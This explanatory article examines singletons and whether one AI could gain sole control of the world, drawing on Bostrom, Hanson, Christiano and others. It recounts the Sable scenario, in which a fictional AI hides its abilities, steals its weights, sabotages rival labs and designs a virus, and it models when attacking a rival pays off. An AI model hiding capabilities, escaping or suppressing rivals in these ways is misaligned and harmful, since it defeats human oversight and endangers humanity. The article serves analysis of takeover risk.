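# Singletons and sudden AI takeover: could one agent end up in control of the world?

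## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can defeat any threat to its supremacy. The agency could be a government, a machine or something looser than either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's long-term future in papers he began circulating in 2001. He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The idea of one power over the whole Earth is much older, and Palladium's critical essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023) treats the singleton as a descendant of the Enlightenment ideal of a single rational world-state.

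Much of the current interest in the term comes from debates about artificial intelligence, which use several other specialized terms. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains. An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what humans want or would accept. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts days to months. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences to expect. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligent agent shapes the future. In a multipolar outcome, several powerful agents do, none of which can dominate the rest.

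*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on these two outcomes, connects the terms as many accounts do. A developer races to build the first AI that can improve itself. The AI improves so quickly that it can cripple rivals who were only slightly behind, and so gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The future then depends on that one AI's goals. According to the essay, a misaligned AI would at best devote the world to some worthless goal and at worst bring about suffering on a vast scale.

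### Bostrom's definition and his examples

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) attributes two powers to the agency at the top. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency could have both powers and seldom use them. The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is, or whether its rule is good.

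Whether something is a singleton depends on who else is within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if an independent space colony or alien civilisation were close enough to interfere with it.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already sketched how such a mind might come to rule. The upload makes itself smarter, which makes it better at finding further improvements. If the process is sudden, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence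 while everybody else stays roughly where they were.

Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency", which he acknowledges is a broad use of the word. In the other, a single moral code spreads across the world and enforces itself. The code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can monitor and punish violations, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may become universal. It makes the world a singleton if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society as a whole. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, also lists a stable alliance of leading powers as a form a singleton could take.

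Bostrom insists that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous number of independent agents who pursue conflicting goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and those agents or their representatives could decide what the singleton does. The only unity it needs is some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. A singleton could therefore be a minimal structure that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that a singleton must be rigid, unimaginative or inclined to micromanage, as large human bureaucracies often are.

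### Why anyone would want one

For Bostrom, the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, every party would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. In an arms race, both sides would prefer that neither had spent the money, but neither dares to stop alone. Bostrom uses one word for such different structures because he thinks that intelligent species that learn to solve these problems on a global scale may develop very differently from species that do not.

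Bostrom first put the idea to serious use in an argument about evolution. He imagines a future population of digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some spend part of their resources on things that are worthwhile but unproductive, such as play, art and friendship. Others spend everything on work and on making more copies, so they multiply faster and end up with nearly all the resources. A state could tax the second group and subsidise the first, but its total output would then fall behind that of states that did neither, and selection would resume among states. Only a singleton, which has no external competitors, could keep the policy up indefinitely. Bostrom leaves open whether evolution would take this course by default, but argues that if it would, only a singleton could prevent it.

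The 2005 note adds other problems that a singleton could solve. A singleton could stop arms races in powerful new weapons, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for; a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts such a race where no singleton exists. It could also prevent a situation in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technology and uses it against everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that whoever gained the technology might form a singleton themselves, but he answers that one set up beforehand could have shared the gains more equally.

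In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom (2017) gives what may be the most practical version of the case for a singleton. Suppose that at some level of technology attack is much cheaper than defence, so that anyone can engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment and nobody can afford to guard against it. In a world with many independent centres of initiative, somebody will eventually release it, whether by accident, in war, for blackmail or out of malice. The chance of avoiding this falls as more actors get the technology. Nobody knows whether any real technology will have this property, but Bostrom worries that the survival of a world unable to coordinate depends on none having it.

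Bostrom's objections to singletons, like his reasons for wanting one, start from the absence of rivals. If a state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, and a whole civilisation would go bad with it. A good singleton might guard against this by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within itself. *Existential Risks* includes, among the ways humanity could lose its potential, a repressive world government that surveillance makes stable and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and picks its goals. Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy, whose burden might outweigh the gains from coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be ruinous in itself, and Bostrom adds that trying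 to prevent one could sometimes be ruinous as well.

### Four cases

The two powers are easier to understand through examples, which also distinguish a singleton from several related ideas.

Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious efforts so far to create limited forms of world government. The United Nations lacks both of a singleton's powers. It cannot tax anyone directly and relies on its members for money and troops, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself. It could not stop a great power that decided to ignore or wreck it. The United Nations is much less than a world government, but even a world government would not necessarily be a singleton, since a weak federation whose members could rearm and leave would not qualify. A singleton can also take other forms, such as the self-enforcing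 code.

The United States in 1945 is a harder case, because it alone had atomic bombs until the first Soviet test in 1949. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, disagreed about whether the country could have used the bombs to dominate the world. One thought that quick strikes on Soviet cities, with more bombs following while the Soviet Union was off balance, might have done it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences against bombers, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. No evidence can settle the question, but at most the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and let it lapse. Either way, the world of 1945 was not a singleton, because the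 United States never governed Soviet territory and did not stop a rival from arming.

A hegemon is a state whose economy and armed forces are so strong that other states usually go along with it. They can still refuse, build weapons or form an alliance against it, although they may suffer heavily for doing so. Hegemony comes in degrees, and a hegemon can have much of Bostrom's second power, for instance by setting the terms of trade. But it lacks his first power, the ability to prevent *any* threat to its supremacy, if a determined coalition could bring it down, even if such coalitions rarely form.

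The last case is an AI that could conquer the world but does not. It has a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position strong enough for complete world domination. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since an AI that could kill most people but would then stop running for lack of electricity would not have this advantage. The idle AI has not carried out a takeover, because that would require it to seize power in a way humans cannot reverse.

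Whether its world is a singleton is less clear, and seems to depend on what the AI would do if challenged. Suppose another laboratory is a year away from building an equally capable system. If the AI could and would stop the project, it already has the final say, even if governments run everything else and have never noticed it. One commenter in the same reading group made the general point that how much a singleton uses its power is a separate matter from whether it has that power. If the AI would let the laboratory finish, it has only an opportunity for supremacy, which ends when the rival system starts up. Bostrom's wording refers to abilities, so someone could call even this passive AI a singleton for the intervening year. That reading fits poorly with the rest of his definition, though, because an AI that decides nothing for the world is hardly its highest decision-making agency.

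A takeover also differs from a singleton in being an event rather than a condition. Several AI systems might seize power together and then hold one another in check, which would be a takeover without a singleton. States might create a singleton by treaty, without anyone seizing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that rapid AI progress would bring, lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate risk from AI takeover. A human takeover of this kind could lead to a singleton run by people.

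### Is the definition too broad?

The concept of a singleton is arguably too broad, since it covers both a universally accepted moral code and a machine that has conquered the Earth. Living under one would be very different from living under the other. People can argue about a moral code, reinterpret it and perhaps abandon it together, but they would have no say over the machine. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of a forum on rationality and AI, notes that a singleton may even obliterate civilisation upon coming to power. In that case, humanity's coordination problems would be gone only because no people were left.

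The leaderless examples may also not meet the definition. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. The conquering machine has both properties by construction, but shared values guarantee neither. Two people who both value their own wealth above everything share a value and will compete because of it, so the convergence Bostrom has in mind must be on goals for the world as a whole. A moral code lacks opponents only while enforcement holds and nobody powerful defects. The EA Forum wiki's entry on the singleton offers a usable test, that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent, and few moral codes in history have come close to passing it.

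The concept's breadth is defensible because Bostrom designed the concept for questions on which the differences between singletons do not matter. If the question is whether anything could restrain digital minds that turn everything into copies of themselves, any agency that could do so would count, whether it was a code, a republic or a machine. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* went further and suggested that a singleton might be able to restrain harmful evolution and nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean.

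Writers on AI have mostly used a narrower definition than Bostrom's. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* uses "AI singleton" only for an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans, and lists a fast takeoff and a monopoly over AI development among the factors that make one more likely. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how an AI takeoff might end, likewise uses the word for a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. The word has also come to be used more loosely. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a military journal, Zweibelson (2023) applies it to an AI that could take over central decision-making for entire organisations or societies. Opposing armies could then each have a singleton, which Bostrom's definition rules out.

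The term's breadth is most misleading when a reason to expect one kind of singleton is mistaken for a reason to expect another. Growing cooperation between states would make a world republic or a stable alliance more likely, but it would be almost no evidence about whether a misaligned AI will end up in control. One can also consistently favour a singleton and oppose the capture of the future by a small group. Bostrom's 2017 article restates the singleton as a regime in which major global coordination problems are solved, and points out that this is compatible both with many human wills shaping the future together and with a few people capturing it.

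### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2002 he called this an open question. In the 2005 note he still called it open, but said he thought the hypothesis more likely true than not. He points to a long historical trend towards larger political units, and to technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, but concedes that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. Palladium disputes the hypothesis, objecting mainly to its assumptions about power and cognition.

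The claim is weaker than it may sound. It sets no date, so "eventually" could cover thousands of years. Any constitution on Bostrom's list would make it true, so a person could accept it and still think that an AI will never rule anyone. Accounts of sudden AI takeover depend on a much more specific claim, that one misaligned system will gain sole control soon after its creation. A remark about technological breakthroughs in Bostrom's note is a starting point for that claim. According to the note, an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could use its superiority to prevent everyone else from catching up.

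## How is a technological lead supposed to become sole control of the world?

Bostrom's remark about a decisive lead leaves out how a lead becomes decisive and why whoever has it would use it. He filled these gaps in *Superintelligence* (2014), mainly in chapters 5 and 6, and many later accounts of sudden AI takeover make roughly the same argument. The argument has five steps, each with its own assumption.

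1. One project pulls ahead by building an AI of roughly human ability before anyone else. This assumes only that rivals do not get there at the same moment.
2. The lead widens, because the AI takes over the work of improving AI. This assumes that improvements do not get harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them, and that rivals cannot simply copy them.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. This assumes that greater intelligence quickly brings greater power, such as weapons, money or influence over people, and that all copies of the AI act together.
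4. The holder uses the advantage to stop every rival. This assumes that it wants control enough to accept the costs and the risk of failure.
5. No new challenger ever forms. This assumes that the holder can notice rival projects anywhere and does not fall apart itself.

This route leads to a singleton only if all five steps hold. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

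*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which a state or company, rather than an AI, takes control by the same path. On this doctrine, the first actor to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close. It then develops weapons and defences good enough to defeat even nuclear deterrence, and neutralises its opponents with little harm to itself. People who hold the doctrine assume that the operators will keep control of their AI. Accounts of AI takeover mostly follow the same reasoning without that assumption. Bostrom, for example, argues that a superintelligence might successfully assert itself against the project that built it as well as against the rest of the world.

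### Does self-improvement widen a lead?

Bostrom's model of growth has two main quantities. Optimization power, O, is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance, R, is how strongly the system resists further improvement. The system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second:

dI/dt = O / R

The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the system itself. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

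Bostrom gives two examples, meant only as illustrations. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work, so its intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, people supply constant effort before the crossover and the system still doubles in ability every 18 months, which implies that it becomes easier to improve as it gets better. If that pattern continues past the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 18 months. Bostrom notes that physical limits would eventually break the pattern.

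Suppose that a second project follows the same path six months behind the leader. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of 18 months, the leader stays about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. On the faster curve, the leader is also about 1.26 times as capable at the crossover, but it is more than twice as capable a year after that and nearly 70 times as capable 17.9 months after the crossover. Self-improvement therefore widens a lead in relative terms only if the doubling time also shrinks. Amadori and colleagues report the doctrine's claim that under exponential progress any gap would keep growing. This is true of the absolute difference between two projects but not of the ratio, which is probably the better guide to who would win a contest.

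Bostrom looked at races between the United States and the Soviet Union to gauge how long a lead the first project might have at the start of a takeoff. The gap between the first to succeed and the second was roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. With a lead of this size, the first project would probably finish a takeoff lasting days or weeks before the second began. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

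The cases in between are less obvious. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before the second project reached the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time. Whether three months would be long enough to act on that advantage is a separate question.

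Followers can narrow a lead by copying ideas, hiring away staff and stealing secrets, and proof that something is possible encourages them. Bostrom replies that a follower who is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees to bribe. He also thinks a rival that could closely watch the leader might still need many months to switch to a better approach. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post about the chapter found this puzzling, because a government with surveillance that good could presumably run the leader's code. Another suggested that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was worse, or might have unsuitable hardware. Both explanations seem possible, but neither would obviously cause a delay of months when the stakes are this high.

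### Hanson's case against a local explosion

Robin Hanson challenged the same part of the argument six years before *Superintelligence*, in a long exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might very quickly go from unremarkable to more powerful than everyone else combined. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster than it does now, but he expected the growth to spread across many projects that traded with and learned from one another.

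Hanson drew partly on the history of farming and industry, each of which sped up growth enormously. The societies that adopted them first gained a lot, but useful ideas leaked out and no single farm or factory overtook the world. Hanson also asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which tells investors that its tools improve one another so well that it will keep them to itself and take over the economy. He thought investors would laugh, although the plan has the same structure as a takeover by a self-improving AI. The nearest real case he could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built tools partly to build better tools. The group was decades ahead in some respects but did not outgrow the rest of the economy.

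These examples reflect Hanson's view that a mind's capability comes mostly from content, a huge stock of knowledge and skills that many people have built up piece by piece. A project that cuts itself off has to produce all of that alone, so one that trades with the rest of the world should beat it.

Yudkowsky replied that economic history is a poor guide because no earlier invention redesigned the brain that produced it. Farming and industry left the human mind much the same. He also pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species with vastly greater abilities. If a few insights can matter that much, a single project might find them first.

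Progress since 2008 partly supports each of them. Language models acquired their abilities largely from text written by millions of people, and the companies that train them depend on chips and talent from the wider economy, much as Hanson would have expected. But the models learn nearly every subject by the same general method, and Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson thought promising, did not lead to general AI. This evidence does not settle what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves.

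In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion to Hanson's by a different argument. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. However, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same output.

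One commenter objected that the team need not outproduce the world, because it could target a few armies or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano answered that a government would be far more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. But he accepted that very rapid gains in capability would probably lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

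### When is a lead decisive?

Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI that set out to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. As *Superintelligence 8* notes, an AI has a "superpower" in one of these areas only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation there, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. An AI with all six would win almost by definition. Proponents still need to argue that some AI will get that far while its nearest competitor, and the weaker AIs that everyone else uses, are well below it.

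*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a small improvement in brains gave humans control of the planet. Davis answered that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared gave no species such control. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, bigger in every way without controlling it.

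Defenders of the argument often cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post pointed out that a few hundred men twice overthrew an empire. Others attributed much of that success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. It is reasonable to conclude that a conqueror may need little direct force. But the conquest is weaker evidence about a rival six months behind, because the Spanish had a far larger lead than that.

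Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states should not race to build AI as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. If we think of AI progress as a series of capability levels, people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level N, an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage even over someone at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no strong reason to believe this. An AI at level 30 might well dominate a world with today's AI, but not a world in which others are at level 29. A decisive advantage may come only from being far ahead, for instance at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15.

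The objection is a good one against any account in which the first superintelligence wins simply by being first. It does not refute Bostrom's account, in which the leader's advantage grows. On the faster of his two growth curves, a follower six months behind is close at the crossover but too far behind to compete a year and a half later. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on how much it widens, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect little widening. Returns to extra computing power and data diminish, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is progressing slowly compared with software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI might keep discovering more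 efficient algorithms, which could produce a large lead.

Competitors can also fight back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally at level two or three, so a state that falls behind may be able to steal the leading model. If theft fails, it could sabotage the project or fire missiles at the data centre.

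These obstacles are more serious for a government trying to win a race than for a misaligned AI. A state can see another state building an enormous data centre, but it might not notice an AI that is hiding what it can do, and so would have no reason to launch a strike. Theft would give a rival state the same model, but a copy of a misaligned AI might well have the same goals as the original. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so the advantage might not go to any human actor.

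KatjaGrace raises a different difficulty. All the instances of an AI might together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still have no strategic advantage, because different people could control different instances. For the lead to end in control by one agent, the instances have to act as a unit. Many accounts give this assumption little attention.

### Would the holder use its advantage?

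Bostrom describes two ways the United States could have used its atomic monopoly before losing it. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened or carried out nuclear strikes on the industry behind any foreign bomb project. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated such a threat or strike. Alternatively, the United States could have traded its monopoly for a strong international government that would be the only nuclear power.

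The American government tried a version of the second course. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled uranium, thorium and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it, and refused. If he had accepted, the plan might have been the start of a fairly benign singleton.

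To explain why the United States did not do more, Bostrom lists several things that restrain human organisations in such a position, and argues that each might be weaker or absent in an AI.

People get less out of each additional unit of a resource, so few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and few states would risk all their territory for a one in ten chance of having ten times as much. An AI whose goal was to produce as much of something as possible, without limit, would be indifferent to both bets and would accept any with better odds. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post applied this to 1945, suggesting that the United States would probably have declined a move with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of its own destruction, whereas an AI that cared about the resources of the whole reachable universe might think it worthwhile.

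People also follow rules that do not maximise anything. They settle for good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as their role requires. And they are often unsure what their actions will lead to. Revolutions that overthrow the old order frequently disappoint the revolutionaries, which is a reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible. A superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

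A group of conspirators must also worry about its own members. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do it again. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the rules that prevent the first step. A single unified agent doesn't have this problem. KatjaGrace similarly observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, it would have been hard for any small group inside the project to do so.

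Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have killed an enormous number of people and cost a great deal of money. Bostrom imagines a country that could instead disarm all others at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. That country would be much more tempted to act. If its lead in persuasion were large enough, the other countries might even disarm voluntarily.

In this part of his argument, Bostrom gives a persuasive list of differences between people and possible machines. The list shows that an AI *could* lack our restraints, but not that an AI trained on human writing and feedback *would*. An AI with modest or bounded goals would also keep some of these restraints. A separate argument is needed to explain why a misaligned AI might want to suppress rivals.

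### What a ruler without rivals needs

Bostrom argues that once its rivals are gone, the winner needs remarkably little capability to stay in charge and shape the distant future. He defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", in which "wise" means patient and careful about risks that could end civilisation. A set of capabilities is above the threshold if a wise system that had them, and that faced no intelligent opposition or competition, could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

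Bostrom thinks present-day humanity is already above this threshold. A wise singleton with our technology could first improve education and collective decision-making, and put off synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it was confident it could handle them. Natural disasters big enough to end humanity are rare, so the delay would add little risk. He suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, although nothing like a singleton could have formed then. A species below the threshold might die out or might get lucky, but a wise singleton above it will almost certainly keep gaining ability until it approaches the limits of what is possible.

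The threshold matters here because it reduces what an AI must be able to do when it takes control. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and mediocre at everything else could acquire the missing skills afterwards, provided nobody was left to interfere. But the definition assumes there is no opposition, so it doesn't help explain how the AI defeated its opponents. It also assumes wisdom, and a reckless singleton far above the threshold could still destroy itself with a technology it did not understand.

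Preventing new opposition also takes work. One of KatjaGrace's commenters argued that for the first AI to remain the only one, it would have to rule out even small, unobtrusive AIs that could hide for thousands of years. Another replied that it could let other AIs exist, as long as it watched them and stepped in if any became too powerful. The reply seems right for the period just after a takeover, when the ruler would know of most of the large data centres and chip factories that a serious competitor would need.

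### A worked case

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a story in which an AI named Sable goes through a version of these steps. Its fictional maker, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours to attack hard mathematical problems. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, Sable performs better the more chips it runs on, as if 200,000 brains were sharing memories. During the run, it develops new ways of thinking that Galvanic's safety training does not cover. It also solves some of the problems in a way it expects Galvanic's next round of training to reinforce, so that later copies will hide their abilities and work together.

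Galvanic then releases Sable to hundreds of large companies. The copies cooperate to steal Sable's weights, the roughly eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, and run a hidden copy on about 2,000 chips. This copy coordinates the rest. It can't make itself smarter through further training without changing its goals, and it doesn't understand intelligence well enough to design a better mind directly. Instead, it secretly replaces the weights of a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the general public. Sable uses the new copies to gather money, followers, robots and access to biological laboratories.

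Galvanic's lead over other companies is only a few months, so Sable holds the others back by corrupting their training runs, stirring up scandals among their researchers and trying to plant subtle errors in the next generation of chips. About five months after its escape, Sable is still not safe. Some laboratories keep their computers off the internet, where Sable cannot reach them. A military laboratory might produce an equal that would demand half of what Sable gains, or a superintelligence that would destroy it.

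Sable is not yet a singleton because it cannot stop every rival. It could already kill nearly everyone with an engineered virus, but it refrains because it still needs people to mine metals and make chips. According to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Sable next uses a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine to design a contagious virus, which seems mild at first and then causes many kinds of cancer. The aim is to weaken human control while the infrastructure keeps running. If the epidemic leaves no government or company able to finish a competing AI, Sable becomes a singleton at that point, some time before the human extinction in the book's title.

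Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but not the path to it, just as one can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt without tracking the molecules. They also write in a footnote that the story could have had thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one. Whether Sable's plan is plausible therefore has little bearing on their thesis. Adler also mentions Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, who fully agrees that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that being very intelligent would let it do enough damage to cause extinction.

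Sable keeps its lead during these months by slowing everybody else down, not by widening it through self-improvement. Hanson's view that no project will improve itself far beyond the rest therefore doesn't rule out this route to sole control. But the story then relies much more on secrecy. For months nobody connects the thefts, the failed training runs and the unexplained break-ins, and the intelligence agencies that do detect something blame foreign hackers. That might happen if people think of AI as just a tool, but it is harder to believe if governments are already watching for an AI that acts this way.

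One project will almost certainly pull ahead. The middle of the argument is doubtful, because a lead of a few months at roughly human level would have to stay hidden or grow very large before competitors only slightly behind found out and struck first. The final two steps, using the advantage and suppressing new rivals, are fairly plausible for a unified AI with open-ended goals, but less so for a human government or an AI that would be content with little.

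## Why would a misaligned superintelligence stop rivals from being built?

The usual argument that a misaligned AI with a decisive lead would stop rival projects starts from what is useful for almost any goal. It doesn't assume that the AI enjoys power. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might want nothing except to make paperclips or calculate digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if it survives, keeps its present goals, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources.

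Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro wrote of "basic drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would get in the way of much else that they want. An AI might likewise stop its rivals without any urge to, because they could get in the way of its goals.

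Stopping rivals follows from the items on Bostrom's list, though it isn't one of them. Suppose the first superintelligence has the goal of making paperclips, and somebody is about to build a second whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. Both could use the same matter and energy. Unlike earthquakes and broken machines, which the first AI can plan around, the second AI would look for weak points in its plans and might be able to take the resources or undo the work. Bostrom concludes that an AI with such a goal would often have reason to remove potential threats to itself and its goals if it could.

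Two agents can come into conflict even if their goals do not look opposed. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Both could get their way in a world of red cubes, but they are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy. AI Impacts ties this conflict to utility maximisation, in which an agent always picks the action with the highest expected value, and questions whether other kinds of goal-directed agent would behave the same way.

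### The people who could build the next one

On this argument, humans are dangerous to a superintelligence mainly because they could build another. They might have little chance of defeating it, but they would still have the knowledge and the chip factories that produced it. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes this point in *The Problem* (2025) and argues that an AI that could easily eliminate all its rivals for good would probably do so.

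In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever superintelligence they build next. He also considers surveillance, but it would have to catch every attempt by clever people trying to evade it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for extinction doesn't depend on this point. An indifferent AI might also kill everyone by using the energy in the biosphere or enclosing the Sun, and MIRI adds that waste heat from very rapid industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable. The point about rivals matters more to whether a singleton would form, because an AI that only wanted resources might destroy humanity as a side effect and then share the solar system with a second AI. An AI concerned about rivals would also have a reason to prevent any challenge.

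Paul Christiano disputed Soares's claim that killing would be easier, replying that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion while using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with a human body. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* similarly points out that people build fences and sign treaties instead of exterminating everything that might harm them.

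These objections are strong when applied to a mature superintelligence. Christiano accepts that killing people might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict, because it may have no other reliable way to keep them from interfering. But the objections concern what happens to humans, and an AI that confined or policed people would still be stopping them from building a competitor.

This would affect more than humans. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, favours a future with many strange kinds of mind. A ruler that kept potential neighbours from ever existing would rule out that future, even if it spared everyone now alive.

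### When is a strike worth the risk?

Having a reason to stop a rival is not the same as having a good enough reason to attack it. In one of their models, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the decision as a gamble. Let V be the value to the AI of attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of leaving the rival alone. Let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of winning. An attack has an expected value of pV + (1 − p)F, which is greater than N when

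p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose V is 1, N is 0.5 and F is 0.2. The AI attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. It may attack even if it thinks it will probably lose, because it risks losing 0.3 for a chance to gain 0.5. Only the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain matters, so doubling all three values would not change the threshold.

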